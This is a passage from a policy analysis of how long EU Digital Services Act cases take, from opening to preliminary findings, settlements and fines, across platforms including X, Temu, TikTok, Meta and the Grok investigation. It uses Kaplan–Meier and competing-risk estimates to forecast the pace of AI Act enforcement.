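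Two pairs could be a coincidence, or the Commission may like to announce a penalty and a settlement together to show the benefits of cooperating. But if the pattern is real, later AI Act cases could be much quicker than the first, when the AI Office will have no earlier case on the same duty to learn from. These six outcomes would also be weaker evidence than six unrelated ones, because what delayed one company's case may have delayed another's.

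### From a decision to changed conduct

The fines did not mark the point at which the companies complied, because the action plans came afterwards.

| Company | Fine | Plan accepted | Deadline for carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Day 718 | Day 940 | Mid-January 2027, about day 1,124 |
| Temu | Day 574 | Day 725 | Late February 2027, about day 848 |
| AliExpress | Day 858 | Decision due by about 20 December 2026 | Not yet set |

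The Commission gave X 60 working days to explain how it would end the deceptive use of the checkmark and 90 to submit a plan for the archive and researchers' access. Ninety working days is at least 18 weeks, so the time allowed for the plan accounts for more than half of the 222 days between the fine and the approval.

Under the plan, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will improve the archive's search features and response times and let outside software query it directly. It will also process researchers' applications faster, give them public data for free and stop forbidding eligible researchers to collect such data automatically.

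In an opinion of 15 June 2026, the European Board for Digital Services called the proposed changes partially adequate, but considered the auditing arrangements too weak and the plan as a whole insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan a month later, after clarifying several points that X must take into account. It could have rejected the plan, but that would have delayed any improvement further. X now has six months to carry out the measures and must then submit an independent audit of them. The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) reported that X had already relabelled its checkmarks from "verified" to "premium".

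The Commission accepted Temu's plan faster, on 26 October, 59 days after the submission deadline. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) lists five measures in the plan, including a risk analysis specific to Temu, reliable ways of measuring whether its safeguards work, and a closer look at how sellers use its features to promote illegal goods. The Commission gave Temu four months to carry out the plan. EconoTimes' *EU Gives Temu Four Months to Carry Out Digital Services Act Plan* (2026) points out that accepting the plan does not establish that shoppers are any less exposed to dangerous products.

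This limitation applies to any case about risk assessment. Temu's breach was a poor risk assessment, and the direct remedy is a better one. A better assessment should lead to safer chargers if the company acts on it, but officials would have to repeat the test purchases to check whether it had. Similarly, if the Commission ordered an AI provider to rewrite its assessment of, say, cyberattack risks, the provider could comply fully some time before the model became any safer, or without changing the model at all.

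Companies can also change their practices before a decision, and both marketplaces say they did. Temu told Jahangir that it had strengthened its risk assessment and user protection since 2024, and AliExpress said the fine ignored its "significant, proactive enhancements". The Commission calculated that AliExpress's breaches lasted at least until June 2025, when it issued the preliminary findings. This calculation doesn't establish how the company behaved in the 13 months between those findings and the fine.

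In the TikTok Lite case, the conduct changed on day 2, before the binding outcome on day 105, which is the reverse of the usual order. X's conduct will change more than 400 days after the decision, even if the company meets its deadline. A forecast of changed conduct therefore can't assume a fixed gap from the first decision. The change may come long before the decision if the provider can switch off whatever the Commission objects to. If the provider has to rebuild a process and prove that it works, a year after the decision is a reasonable guess.

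### The fines in court

X's side challenged its fine at the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026, 73 days after the decision. Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA* reports three appeals, from Elon Musk, X and xAI Holdings, while The Record's *Musk and X launch legal appeal against EU's record €120 million fine* mentions four listings on the court's website. The appeals were still pending after X agreed to the action plan and the Commission approved it in July.

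EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) sets out the eight arguments in X.AI Holdings' appeal. Several concern who is liable. The company says that the Commission never designated it under the DSA and had no right to treat it, Musk and two other X companies as a "single economic entity". It also argues that the Commission read the rules on deceptive design, advertising archives and researchers' access too broadly. It objects to the fine partly because, in its view, the Commission did not allow for the novelty of the breach. When the Commission fined AliExpress five months after that appeal, it expressly counted the newness of the DSA in AliExpress's favour.

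The argument most directly relevant to AI Act cases is X.AI Holdings' claim that the Commission relied on undisclosed evidence and refused full access to its documents. Access to the file works in almost the same way under the AI Act, so a judgment for the company could oblige the Commission to change the rules for model providers too. Until the court rules, officials have a reason to be especially careful about disclosure in the first AI Act cases, which would slow them down.

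Temu's owner, PDD Holdings, and its subsidiary Whaleco Technology have also appealed, according to *Temu companies appealing €200m EU fine* (Tar and Crofts, 2026). DW reported that AliExpress said after its fine in July that it planned to appeal too.

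## Cases that have not been decided

Between December 2023 and October 2026 the Commission opened 16 cases under the DSA. It has settled or decided every part of only two, the AliExpress and TikTok Lite cases. The other 14 were still at least partly open on 6 December 2026. Five of them were more than two years old: both cases against Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram), TikTok's main case, and the open parts of the X and Temu cases. A forecast based only on finished cases would underestimate how long cases take, because quick cases finish first. It must also include the open cases, with the time each has lasted so far.

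### One opening, several findings

Most of the oldest cases covered several subjects from the start, and the Commission has issued preliminary findings on those subjects one or two at a time. The table shows this for TikTok and Meta. The dates come from the Commission's list of designated services, except the date for scam advertisements, because the Commission announced those findings after it last updated the list.

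| Case | Subject of the findings | Findings issued | Wait for a decision by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, opened 19 February 2024 | Advertising archive | Day 451 | Settled after 204 days |
| | Researchers' access to data | Day 613 | 408 days |
| | Addictive design | Day 718 | 303 days |
| | Minors' accounts | Day 886 | 135 days |
| | Recommendation feed | Day 991 | 30 days |
| Meta, opened 30 April 2024 | Researchers' access; users' reports and appeals | Day 542 | 408 days |
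| | Scam advertisements | Day 947 | 3 days |
| Meta on minors, opened 16 May 2024 | Children under 13 | Day 713 | 221 days |
| | Addictive design | Day 785 | 149 days |

TikTok's case took 451 days to reach its first findings, 655 to produce a binding outcome (the advertising commitments) and 991 to reach its latest findings, and it is still open after 1,021 days. The first two figures matter most here because the forecast is about the first findings and the first binding outcome in an AI Act case. Meta's two cases took 542 and 713 days to reach their first findings, and neither has produced a binding outcome.

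The later figures are harder to interpret, because the Commission doesn't publish the date officials began serious work on each subject. The five sets of findings on TikTok came between 105 and 168 days apart, roughly as we would expect if one team were working through a list. In that case, much of the 991 days before the findings on the feed was spent waiting for officials to finish earlier subjects. Officials may instead have worked on everything at once and found the feed the hardest part.

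Splitting a case makes more work for the Commission, because each set of findings starts a new round of file access, replies and consultation with the Board. But it also lets the Commission act on whichever parts are ready. If the Commission had saved everything for a single document, TikTok might still be waiting for its first findings, and the advertising commitments would probably not exist.

The Commission can also widen a case that is already open. In January 2026 it extended its 2023 investigation of X to cover more of the company's duties on recommendation systems, according to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026). Any findings on that subject will come more than 1,000 days after the investigation opened, but much sooner after the extension.

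### What the Commission found against Meta and TikTok

On 24 October 2025 the Commission announced preliminary findings that TikTok and Meta gave researchers too little access to public data. It also preliminarily found that Meta lacked simple ways for users to report illegal content and effective ways for them to challenge moderation decisions (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

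The Commission had set out its view of the duty to give researchers access 469 days earlier, in its findings against X, but that doesn't seem to have made the later findings quick. This weakens the idea, suggested by the Temu and AliExpress cases, that officials work out what a duty requires once and then apply the answer rapidly to other companies. They may have saved effort on the law but still needed to collect evidence about each company, or they may have been busy with other subjects.

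The findings on addictive design fit the idea better. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that in February 2026 the Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, which keeps presenting new videos and could push users into "autopilot mode". Five months later the Commission used the same phrase about Instagram and Facebook. *DSA tracker #10*, from the newsletter datalawgy, quotes the Commission's complaints that Meta had disregarded information about how long minors use its services at night, and that users could easily dismiss its tools for limiting screen time. The Commission wants Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default.

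Two other sets of findings concern children's accounts. Meta's terms set a minimum age of 13, but the Commission thinks Meta's measures for enforcing it don't work, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission also objects that TikTok lets minors make their accounts public and can then recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any other user.

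The findings of 6 November 2026 concern TikTok's "For You" feed, which recommends more of whatever a user has watched. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes the resulting "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission is investigating the same effect on Facebook and Instagram but has not issued findings on it. In its addictive design cases, the Commission issued findings to Meta 154 days after it issued them to TikTok. A similar gap would put Meta's rabbit-hole findings in April 2027, nearly three years after the Meta case opened.

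The scam-advertising findings of 3 December 2026 show how evidence can accumulate while a case is open. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had not properly assessed common tactics, such as AI-generated advertisements in which public figures appear to recommend investments, and had failed to detect fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk. The Commission used Meta's replies to its requests, outside evidence, and complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators.

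The Commission also found that the risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk assessments. Only the first could have existed in April 2024, because the duty to write them took effect in August 2023. The Commission could not have made this argument in the first year of the case. It could have made a narrower argument about a single bad assessment, as it later did against Temu, and would probably have finished sooner. Under the AI Act, the AI Office will also have to choose between a quick, narrow case and a slow one about a pattern of conduct.

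### Elections, pornography sites and the newer cases

The Commission had issued no preliminary findings on the following matters. Some are whole cases, and others are parts of cases that had already led to findings or fines on other subjects.

| Matter | Opened | Age on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| X: illegal content and manipulation of information | 18 December 2023 | 1,084 days |
| Meta: rabbit holes | 16 May 2024 | 934 days |
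| Temu: addictive design, recommendations, researchers' access | 31 October 2024 | 766 days |
| TikTok: elections | 17 December 2024 | 719 days |
| X: Grok | 26 January 2026 | 314 days |
| Shein | 17 February 2026 | 292 days |
| Snapchat | 26 March 2026 | 255 days |
| Booking.com | 21 October 2026 | 46 days |

On 5 December 2024 the Commission ordered TikTok to keep documents relating to the Romanian elections, and it opened proceedings only 12 days later. It has announced no step in the election case since. Splitting explains this delay less easily than the delays in TikTok's main case, because the election case is much narrower in subject. The Commission may have needed the same officials for the main case. The difficulty of the subject may matter too, since the oldest item in the table, the rest of the X case, also concerns the manipulation of information. It is much harder to show that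 a platform's poor precautions helped someone manipulate an election than to show that a charger is dangerous, which an outside tester can do by buying one.

On 27 May 2025 the Commission opened cases against the pornography sites Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos. It issued findings 303 days later, on 26 March 2026, that the sites had not properly assessed the risks to minors or introduced effective age checks. The Commission's list records findings against all of them except XVideos, but other reports of the announcement include XVideos. If the list is right, the XVideos case had gone 558 days without findings by 6 December.

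These findings were quick by DSA standards; only X and Temu received their first findings sooner. All four cases concerned the protection of minors, and anyone who visits one of the sites can see whether it checks ages. The cases therefore support the idea that enforcement moves faster when officials can get the evidence without the company's help. But they aren't four independent examples, because the Commission opened them on the same day and handled them together. It had still not decided any of them 255 days after the findings.

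On the day the Commission opened its case against Stripchat, it also ended the site's designation as a very large platform because the site had too few users. The special duties for very large platforms stopped applying to Stripchat four months later, and the Commission issued its findings six months after that. A company can therefore leave the strictest tier of the DSA without ending the case about its earlier conduct. The Commission could presumably also continue a case against an AI provider that withdrew a model during an investigation.

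The Commission is investigating Shein, a shopping platform, over addictive rewards, the transparency of its recommendations and the sale of illegal products, including child-like sex dolls. datalawgy's *DSA tracker #8* quotes the Commission's explanation that it opened the case after studying Shein's risk assessments and its replies to three requests for information. The Commission had sent the first request 599 days before it opened the case. In the Snapchat case, which concerns child safety and the sale of prohibited products such as vapes, the Commission relied on replies to a request it had sent only 167 days before it opened the case.

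The Snapchat case also had a head start, because the Dutch regulator had been investigating vape sales on the app since September 2025 and the Commission took over that work when it opened its own case. Findings within a year would therefore be weaker evidence of the Commission's speed than they appear. The Booking.com case, about fraudulent listings, phishing and advertisements that may not be clearly labelled, is too new to be much help in estimating how long cases take.

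### Grok

The investigation of Grok is the DSA case closest to an AI Act case. *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*, from heise online, describes Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, as a general-purpose AI model built into X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could have Grok make sexualised versions of photographs of real people. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The digital rights network EDRi put the number of images made without consent at more than three million.

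The Commission is investigating whether X failed to properly assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok to its platform, including the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to users' wellbeing. It is also investigating whether X failed to send it a special risk assessment before launching functions that would have a critical effect on those risks.

The Commission should be able to prove the missing assessment fairly easily, because it only has to show that X did not send one in time. X's three annual reports should also help. Vergnolle found that none of them mentions Grok as a possible risk, and that one classes the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Officials could compare the reports with what happened, as they compared Temu's assessment with the chargers they had bought.

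X might argue that Grok is a separate service that it had no duty to assess. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links and concluded that Grok, which is available in three variants, is either part of X or a related system, so the duty covers it. This is probably the better reading, at least for functions that people can use inside X, but the Commission has not yet ruled on it. The Commission would need to rule carefully, because its answer will affect every platform that adds a chatbot.

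The Commission said it might impose interim measures "in the absence of meaningful adjustments to the X service", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*. X had by then limited image creation to paying subscribers. The threat was weaker than in the TikTok Lite case, where the Commission announced that it intended to impose interim measures.

The Irish Labour Party's *Letter to the Commission X ban* (2026) argued in January that the harm already justified decisive enforcement and that preparatory steps might not protect people adequately. The Commission's list shows no interim measures against X since then. One possible reason is that such measures require an urgent risk of serious damage, and each restriction X places on the feature makes urgency harder to show, even if the original breach remains. The Commission may also have been reluctant to take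 such a drastic step against an American company.

By 6 December the Grok case had lasted 314 days without preliminary findings, although IT-Online reported that the Commission had said at the opening that the risks seemed to have materialised already. The Commission issued preliminary findings within that time in the first X case, the Temu case and the cases against pornography sites. It took longer in TikTok's main case, the AliExpress case and both Meta cases, so the Grok case is not yet slow by DSA standards. If the Commission issues preliminary findings before late April 2027, it will still have reached that stage faster than in any of those four.

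The Commission had prepared for a long investigation. Before opening the case, it ordered X to keep documents about Grok until the end of 2026, as VOI's *EU Orders X to Keep Grok-Related Documents Until End of 2026* reported. It will have to extend that order soon if it still wants the documents kept. The EU has since passed a ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs, and it took effect in the first week of December. Lawmakers agreed the ban in less time than the Commission has already spent on the case, and the Commission still hasn't decided whether X broke the Digital Services Act.

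In both the TikTok Lite and Grok cases, the Commission suspected a company of launching a risky feature without first assessing it. TikTok withdrew its feature, whereas X restricted Grok but kept it. An AI provider is unlikely to withdraw its main model to satisfy the Commission, so the Grok case is a better guide to AI Act enforcement than TikTok Lite. The Grok case may still be easier than those the AI Office will face, because the Commission can decide it by examining how X introduced Grok, without judging how well xAI trained and tested the model.

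### Is the Commission too slow?

Politicians and campaigners have complained about slow enforcement since at least 2025. Agence Europe's *Legislation on digital services* reported that twenty members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission in May 2025 about a "500-day delay" in the X case, which they said risked undermining the DSA's credibility. EDRi welcomed the Grok investigation as a late first step. BEUC's *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns* reported that consumer groups pressed for faster work on scam advertisements. The groups filed complaints in May 2026, and the findings against Meta came about seven months later. BEUC now wants the Commission to investigate TikTok and Google over scams too.

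Vergnolle's version of the complaint is harder to answer. She doubts that the Commission will enforce the DSA effectively against disinformation or addictive design if it can't do so against child sexual abuse material, which nobody seriously disputes is illegal. Her argument is about whether the case has meaningful consequences, not only how soon they come, so the Commission still has time to prove her wrong.

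In January 2025 Virkkunen and the justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, promised to conclude the X case "as early as legally possible", according to GigaLaw's *EU Officials Committed to Probe of X's Violation of Content Law*. The fine came almost 11 months later. The law would have allowed a decision within weeks of X receiving its findings in July 2024, so they presumably meant as early as they could be confident of winning in court.

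In September 2026, after the US government backed Musk's legal challenge to the fine, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission enforces its laws "with a solid case" and is ready to defend its position in court (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

The Commission runs a real risk of losing in court. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis for the addictive-design findings against Meta contestable and says the findings are easier to understand as strategy and symbolism. If that criticism is right, the Commission announced those findings too readily, and rushing to a fine would make matters worse. Legal caution could therefore reasonably explain the wait between findings and a decision. It explains less well why the Commission has issued no findings in the election case after nearly two years, since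 findings are only provisional.

At the end of 2025 there were signs that enforcement would speed up. Bloomberg Government's *EU Probe of Musk’s X Tests Bloc’s Digital Clout in Trump Era* (2025) reported that Virkkunen wanted to conclude several investigations of technology companies by the end of December. The next day the Commission fined X and accepted TikTok's commitments. In *As EU DSA enforcement ramps up, 2026 will be a crucial year*, Brandstätter and Tar (2025) took the fine as a sign that enforcement would probably accelerate.

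The Commission announced preliminary findings on one day in 2024, on four days in 2025 and on seven days in 2026 up to 6 December. It reached only one binding outcome in 2024, three in 2025 and two in 2026. As a result, eight sets of findings against Meta and TikTok were awaiting a decision, along with those against the pornography sites. The two oldest, on researchers' access, had already been pending longer than the findings against Temu or AliExpress were before those companies were fined, though not as long as those against X. The Commission may decide several of these together in 2027, but at the rate of the last two years it would need about three years to decide all eight.

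The companies' public replies suggest that few of these cases will settle quickly. TikTok called the addictive-design findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means. It rejected the findings on its feed as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). Meta "firmly" rejected the scam findings and said it fights scams and the criminals behind them, according to the Associated Press, relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

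Companies can easily make public statements of this kind and still settle, so the remedies are a better reason to expect TikTok and Meta to fight. TikTok could improve its advertising archive without changing what most users see. The Commission now wants it to stop using viewing time to choose videos, and wants Meta to turn off infinite scroll by default. Both changes would probably reduce the time people spend on the apps, and therefore the companies' advertising revenue. An AI provider would have a similar reason to resist if the AI Office asked it to restrict what its best model can do, but much less reason if the Office asked for a fuller set of documents.

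## Calculating a base rate from the case durations

A forecast for the AI Act needs two base rates from the DSA record: how long cases take to reach preliminary findings and to produce a binding outcome. The table gives both durations for all 16 cases, along with the time to a fine, in days from the opening of the case. A plus sign marks a censored case, in which the event had not happened by 6 December 2026, so the figure is a minimum.

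| Case | Opened | Preliminary findings | First binding outcome | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (first case) | 18 December 2023 | 207 | 718 | 718 |
| TikTok (main case) | 19 February 2024 | 451 | 655 | 1,021+ |
| AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | 461 | 461 | 858 |
| TikTok Lite | 22 April 2024 | None | 105 | None |
| Meta (main case) | 30 April 2024 | 542 | 944 | 950+ |
| Meta on minors | 16 May 2024 | 713 | 934+ | 934+ |
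| Temu | 31 October 2024 | 270 | 574 | 574 |
| TikTok on elections | 17 December 2024 | 719+ | 719+ | 719+ |
| Pornhub | 27 May 2025 | 303 | 558+ | 558+ |
| Stripchat | 27 May 2025 | 303 | 558+ | 558+ |
| XNXX | 27 May 2025 | 303 | 558+ | 558+ |
| XVideos | 27 May 2025 | 303 | 558+ | 558+ |
| X on Grok | 26 January 2026 | 314+ | 314+ | 314+ |
| Shein | 17 February 2026 | 292+ | 292+ | 292+ |
| Snapchat | 26 March 2026 | 255+ | 255+ | 255+ |
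| Booking.com | 21 October 2026 | 46+ | 46+ | 46+ |

Most of the dates come from the European Commission's list of designated services, which was last updated on 6 November 2026 and so lacks a later settlement with Meta. Meta had promised to simplify how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, and on 30 November the Commission made those promises binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). The settlement raises the number of binding outcomes under the DSA from six to seven and leaves only one of the two Meta cases without one.

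The settlement came 402 days after the findings it addressed, about twice as long as TikTok's settlement over its advertising archive took. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026) adds that the Commission dropped two other parts of the same case that day because the conditions for continuing were not met. Part of a case can therefore end without a fine or a commitment. The Commission has not yet decided on the findings about researchers' access and scam advertisements.

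The European Commission (2026) confirmed in a notice published through its office in Bulgaria that XVideos is one of the four pornography sites with findings, so the table lists 303 days for it, as for the other three.

Deciding what counts as one case takes some judgement. The three TikTok rows follow the European Commission's own count, since *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024) calls the election case its third investigation of the company. The Grok row is more debatable because the Commission announced that investigation together with an extension of its first case against X, and whether it is counted separately affects the result.

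### Why the average fine is misleading

The simplest calculation uses only the three fines, which came on days 574, 718 and 858. The median is 718 days and the mean is 717. A forecaster might conclude that a typical case leads to a fine in just under two years.

But four cases had already lasted longer than 718 days without a fine: TikTok's election case (719 days), the two Meta cases (934 and 950) and TikTok's main case (1,021). They don't affect the median, which includes only cases that ended in a fine. The DSA's strictest duties had applied for little more than three years by December 2026, so a case that takes four years to reach a fine couldn't have finished yet. If the Commission had fined Meta over minors on 7 December, the median would have risen from 718 to 788 days, even though officials would have been working at the same speed.

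Treating the open cases as if they had ended on 6 December would understate how long they take. The Booking.com case, for example, would count as having taken 46 days, even though it was still open.

### The Kaplan–Meier method

In 1958, Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard method for estimating durations when some cases are still open. Medical researchers use it to estimate how long patients survive when many are still alive at the end of a study. The method counts each open case as unresolved up to its current length and leaves it out of the calculation for longer durations.

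On each day when at least one case reaches the event, take the number of cases that had lasted that long without reaching it (*n*) and the number that reached it that day (*d*). The share that got through the day without the event is 1 − *d*/*n*. Multiplying these shares together gives the estimated chance that a case is still waiting after any given day:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … for every event up to day t

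The median is the first day on which this chance is one half or less.

For preliminary findings, the calculation starts with 16 cases. Booking.com leaves the count at day 46 because its later outcome is unknown. TikTok Lite leaves at day 105, when it closed without findings. That leaves 14 cases on day 207, when X received its findings, so the chance of still waiting after that day is 13/14, or 92.9%. Snapchat leaves at day 255. Temu received its findings on day 270, when it was one of 12 cases left, which multiplies the chance by 11/12 and lowers it to 85.1%. The remaining lines work in the same way.

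| Day | Case receiving findings | Cases still waiting | Multiply by | Chance of still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 207 | X | 14 | 13/14 | 92.9% |
| 270 | Temu | 12 | 11/12 | 85.1% |
| 303 | Four pornography sites | 10 | 6/10 | 51.1% |
| 451 | TikTok | 5 | 4/5 | 40.9% |
| 461 | AliExpress | 4 | 3/4 | 30.6% |
| 542 | Meta | 3 | 2/3 | 20.4% |
| 713 | Meta on minors | 2 | 1/2 | 10.2% |

The Shein case drops out of the calculation between the second and third lines, and the Grok case between the third and fourth. The chance that a case still has no preliminary findings first falls below half on day 451, so the median time to preliminary findings is 451 days, or nearly 15 months. The chance was already down to 51.1% on day 303, so a slightly lower figure there would have made the median 303 days.

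The same procedure gives the time to a first binding outcome. Partial outcomes, such as TikTok's commitments on advertising, are included because they also count in the AI Act forecast.

| Day | Case with a binding outcome | Cases still waiting | Multiply by | Chance of still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | TikTok Lite | 15 | 14/15 | 93.3% |
| 461 | AliExpress | 11 | 10/11 | 84.8% |
| 574 | Temu | 6 | 5/6 | 70.7% |
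| 655 | TikTok | 5 | 4/5 | 56.6% |
| 718 | X | 4 | 3/4 | 42.4% |
| 944 | Meta | 1 | 0/1 | 0% |

The median is 718 days, about 23½ months. It equals the median of the three fines only because the X fine is the midpoint in both calculations. The two medians measure different things, since this one includes commitments and accounts for cases that are still open.

By day 944, Meta's main case was the only one left in the count, so the estimate had to fall to zero when that case settled. The last line of the table is therefore not evidence that every case produces something within 944 days. The method gives almost no information about what happens after day 719.

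For a forecast, the chances at fixed dates are more useful than the medians. A DSA case had a 49% chance of reaching preliminary findings within a year of opening, and a 7% chance of producing a binding outcome in that time. Within two years, the chances were 90% and 58%.

Officials expected the cases to finish much sooner. *EU to finalize probes into tech platforms soon* (The Jakarta Post, 2025) reported that in September 2025, more than a year after the technology envoy's mistaken forecast, Virkkunen said cases against X, Facebook and other platforms would be finished in the "coming weeks and months". Of the six platforms named in that story (AliExpress, Temu, Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok), only AliExpress had no case still open more than 14 months later. Both officials knew far more about the cases than any outsider and were still too optimistic, which is a good argument for starting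 from the record rather than from officials' expectations.

### The chance of a fine

An estimate of the time to a fine must also account for cases that can no longer lead to one. The Commission closed the whole TikTok Lite case by accepting commitments, but an ordinary Kaplan–Meier estimate would treat it as if it might still produce a fine later, as Shein's might. Statisticians call such a closure a competing outcome, because it rules out a fine, and they calculate the chance of each outcome separately.

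The chance of a fine on a given day is the chance that a case has had neither a fine nor a full settlement before then, multiplied by the share of remaining cases fined that day. TikTok Lite was one of 15 remaining cases when it ended on day 105, so the chance of a case having had neither outcome by the end of that day was 14/15. The other figures are calculated the same way.

| Day | Company fined | Chance of reaching that day | Share fined | Added chance | Total chance of a fine |
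|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 574 | Temu | 93.3% | 1/7 | 13.3 points | 13% |
| 718 | X | 80.0% | 1/6 | 13.3 points | 27% |
| 858 | AliExpress | 66.7% | 1/4 | 16.7 points | 43% |

Partial commitments don't count as a competing outcome here, because the Commission can still fine the company on the remaining points, as it did with AliExpress.

The chance of a fine by day 718 was therefore 27%, compared with the 50% implied by the simple median. The cumulative chance never reaches 50%, so these cases don't yet give a median time to a fine. Counting TikTok Lite as unfinished rather than settled would have raised the final figure to 46%. The correction is small because only one case has settled completely, but it would grow if companies settled whole cases more often.

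By day 718, there was a 28% chance that a Digital Services Act case's first binding outcome had been a fine and a 29% chance that it had been commitments. A forecast that assumes the first AI Act case will end in a fine therefore leaves out about half of the likely outcomes.

Fully resolving a case takes much longer. Only the TikTok Lite and AliExpress cases have no parts left open, and the same method gives a 25% chance that a case will be fully resolved by day 858.

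### Why a constant rate fits badly

A quicker way to handle unfinished cases is to divide the number of outcomes by the total days that cases have spent waiting, and assume that this rate applies to every case on every day. The 16 cases waited a total of 8,249 days, counting each up to its first binding outcome or, if it had none, to 6 December 2026. Six reached an outcome, which is one for every 1,375 case-days. Under a constant rate, the median wait is 1,375 days multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693), or 953 days.

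This estimate is eight months longer than the Kaplan–Meier median, and it is also unstable. If the Meta settlement had come a week later, the calculation on 6 December would have used five outcomes in 8,255 case-days and given a median of 1,144 days. The settlement shortened the estimate by more than six months but left the Kaplan–Meier median at 718 days.

The main fault is the assumption of a constant rate, which suits events that are as likely on the first day as on the thousandth, such as a phone being struck by lightning. Enforcement officials have to collect evidence, write findings and read the company's reply before they can decide, so a binding outcome in the early months is unlikely unless the company gives in. The DSA cases produced one outcome in 5,027 case-days during their first year and five in 3,222 case-days after that, a rate nearly eight times as high.

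A constant rate therefore gives a 23% chance of a binding outcome within a year, compared with 7% from Kaplan–Meier. By day 718, the constant rate gives the lower chance, 41% compared with 58%. A forecaster using the constant rate would overestimate the chance of a quick AI Act decision and underestimate the chance of one in the second year.

Because cases proceed in stages, a forecaster should also start a new count when the Commission issues findings. Five cases have gone from first findings to a binding outcome, and five more are waiting for one. The Kaplan–Meier median for that step is 402 days. This counts AliExpress as zero days because its commitments came on the same day as its findings, which is questionable because the two dealt with different subjects. Counting to the AliExpress fine instead gives 397 days, so the median is about 13 months either way. Adding 402 days to the first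 stage's median of 451 gives more than the 718-day median for the whole process, because the medians of separate stages don't generally sum to the median of the whole.

### How much depends on the counting

Several choices behind these estimates are debatable. The table shows how changing one choice at a time affects the two medians.

| Change | Median to findings | Median to first binding outcome |
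|---|---|---|
| No change | 451 days | 718 days |
| Count the four pornography sites as one case | 461 days | 718 days |
| Leave out TikTok Lite | 451 days | 718 days |
| Treat Grok as part of the first X case | 303 days | 718 days |
| Use only the eight cases opened by the end of 2024 | 461 days | 655 days |

The first change is the best justified, because the Commission handled those four cases together. Merging them moves the median time to findings by only ten days, but it lowers the chance of findings within a year from 49% to 31%.

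Leaving out the case on TikTok Lite's rewards programme also seems reasonable, because an AI provider is unlikely to give up a product within two days. Leaving it out changes neither median, but it lowers the chance of a binding outcome within a year from 7% to zero, because no other DSA case has produced one that quickly. The 7% therefore depends on a single case, but zero is too low for a forecast, because an AI provider might well settle a small matter early.

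Removing the Grok case, which is still open and has had no findings, cuts the median time to findings by about five months, from 451 days to 303. The four pornography sites reached findings on day 303, and removing Grok lowers the estimated chance of still waiting after that day from 51% to 47%, just below the halfway point that sets the median. Merging the four sites as well would prevent this. The median time to findings is therefore better stated as somewhere between 10 and 15 months than as exactly 451 days. The figure of 718 days to a binding outcome is much more stable.

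Comparing early and later cases tests whether the Commission has become faster. The median time to findings is 461 days for the eight cases opened by the end of 2024 and 303 days for the eight opened since. But the later figure comes entirely from the pornography sites. Four of the other later cases have had no findings, and the oldest of those, Grok, had lasted longer than 303 days. The later cases have produced no binding outcomes, but this is weak evidence of a slowdown, because only a quarter of the early cases had produced one by day 558, the age of the pornography cases.

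Kaplan–Meier also assumes that an open case will go on to behave like the cases that lasted longer, which would be wrong if the Commission had quietly abandoned some of the open ones. The election case seems the most likely of these to have been abandoned, but it is still active and should be counted as censored. The Commission promised in 2024 to investigate it "as a matter of priority" and has announced no findings since. On 8 October 2026, however, spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission was still asking TikTok for a large amount of evidence, and that other European elections might supply more, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026).

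Six outcomes are too few for a precise estimate, even with every choice settled. The chance of a binding outcome by day 718 has a standard 95% confidence interval (a range wide enough to contain the true value in about 95 of 100 such studies) of 28% to 90%. For the median time to a binding outcome, the lower limit is 574 days, and there are too few data to give an upper limit. The interval for the median time to findings is 303 to 542 days, or 270 to 713 if the pornography sites count as one case.

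These intervals are still too narrow. The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but the same officials handled all of them and the Commission tends to announce related decisions together. It also leaves out the uncertainty about whether AI Act cases will resemble DSA cases.

### From the first request to the opening

All the figures so far measure time from the opening of a case. The wait before a case opens varies even more. The next table shows the time between the Commission's first request for information to each company, on any subject, and the opening of the first case against that company.

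| Company or service | Days from first request to opening |
|---|---|
| X | 67 |
| TikTok | 123 |
| Temu | 125 |
| AliExpress | 129 |
| Meta | 194 |
| Pornhub, Stripchat, XVideos | 348 each |
| Shein | 599 |
| Snapchat | 867 |
| Booking.com | 1,007 |
| Eleven other services | No case after at least 1,053 days |

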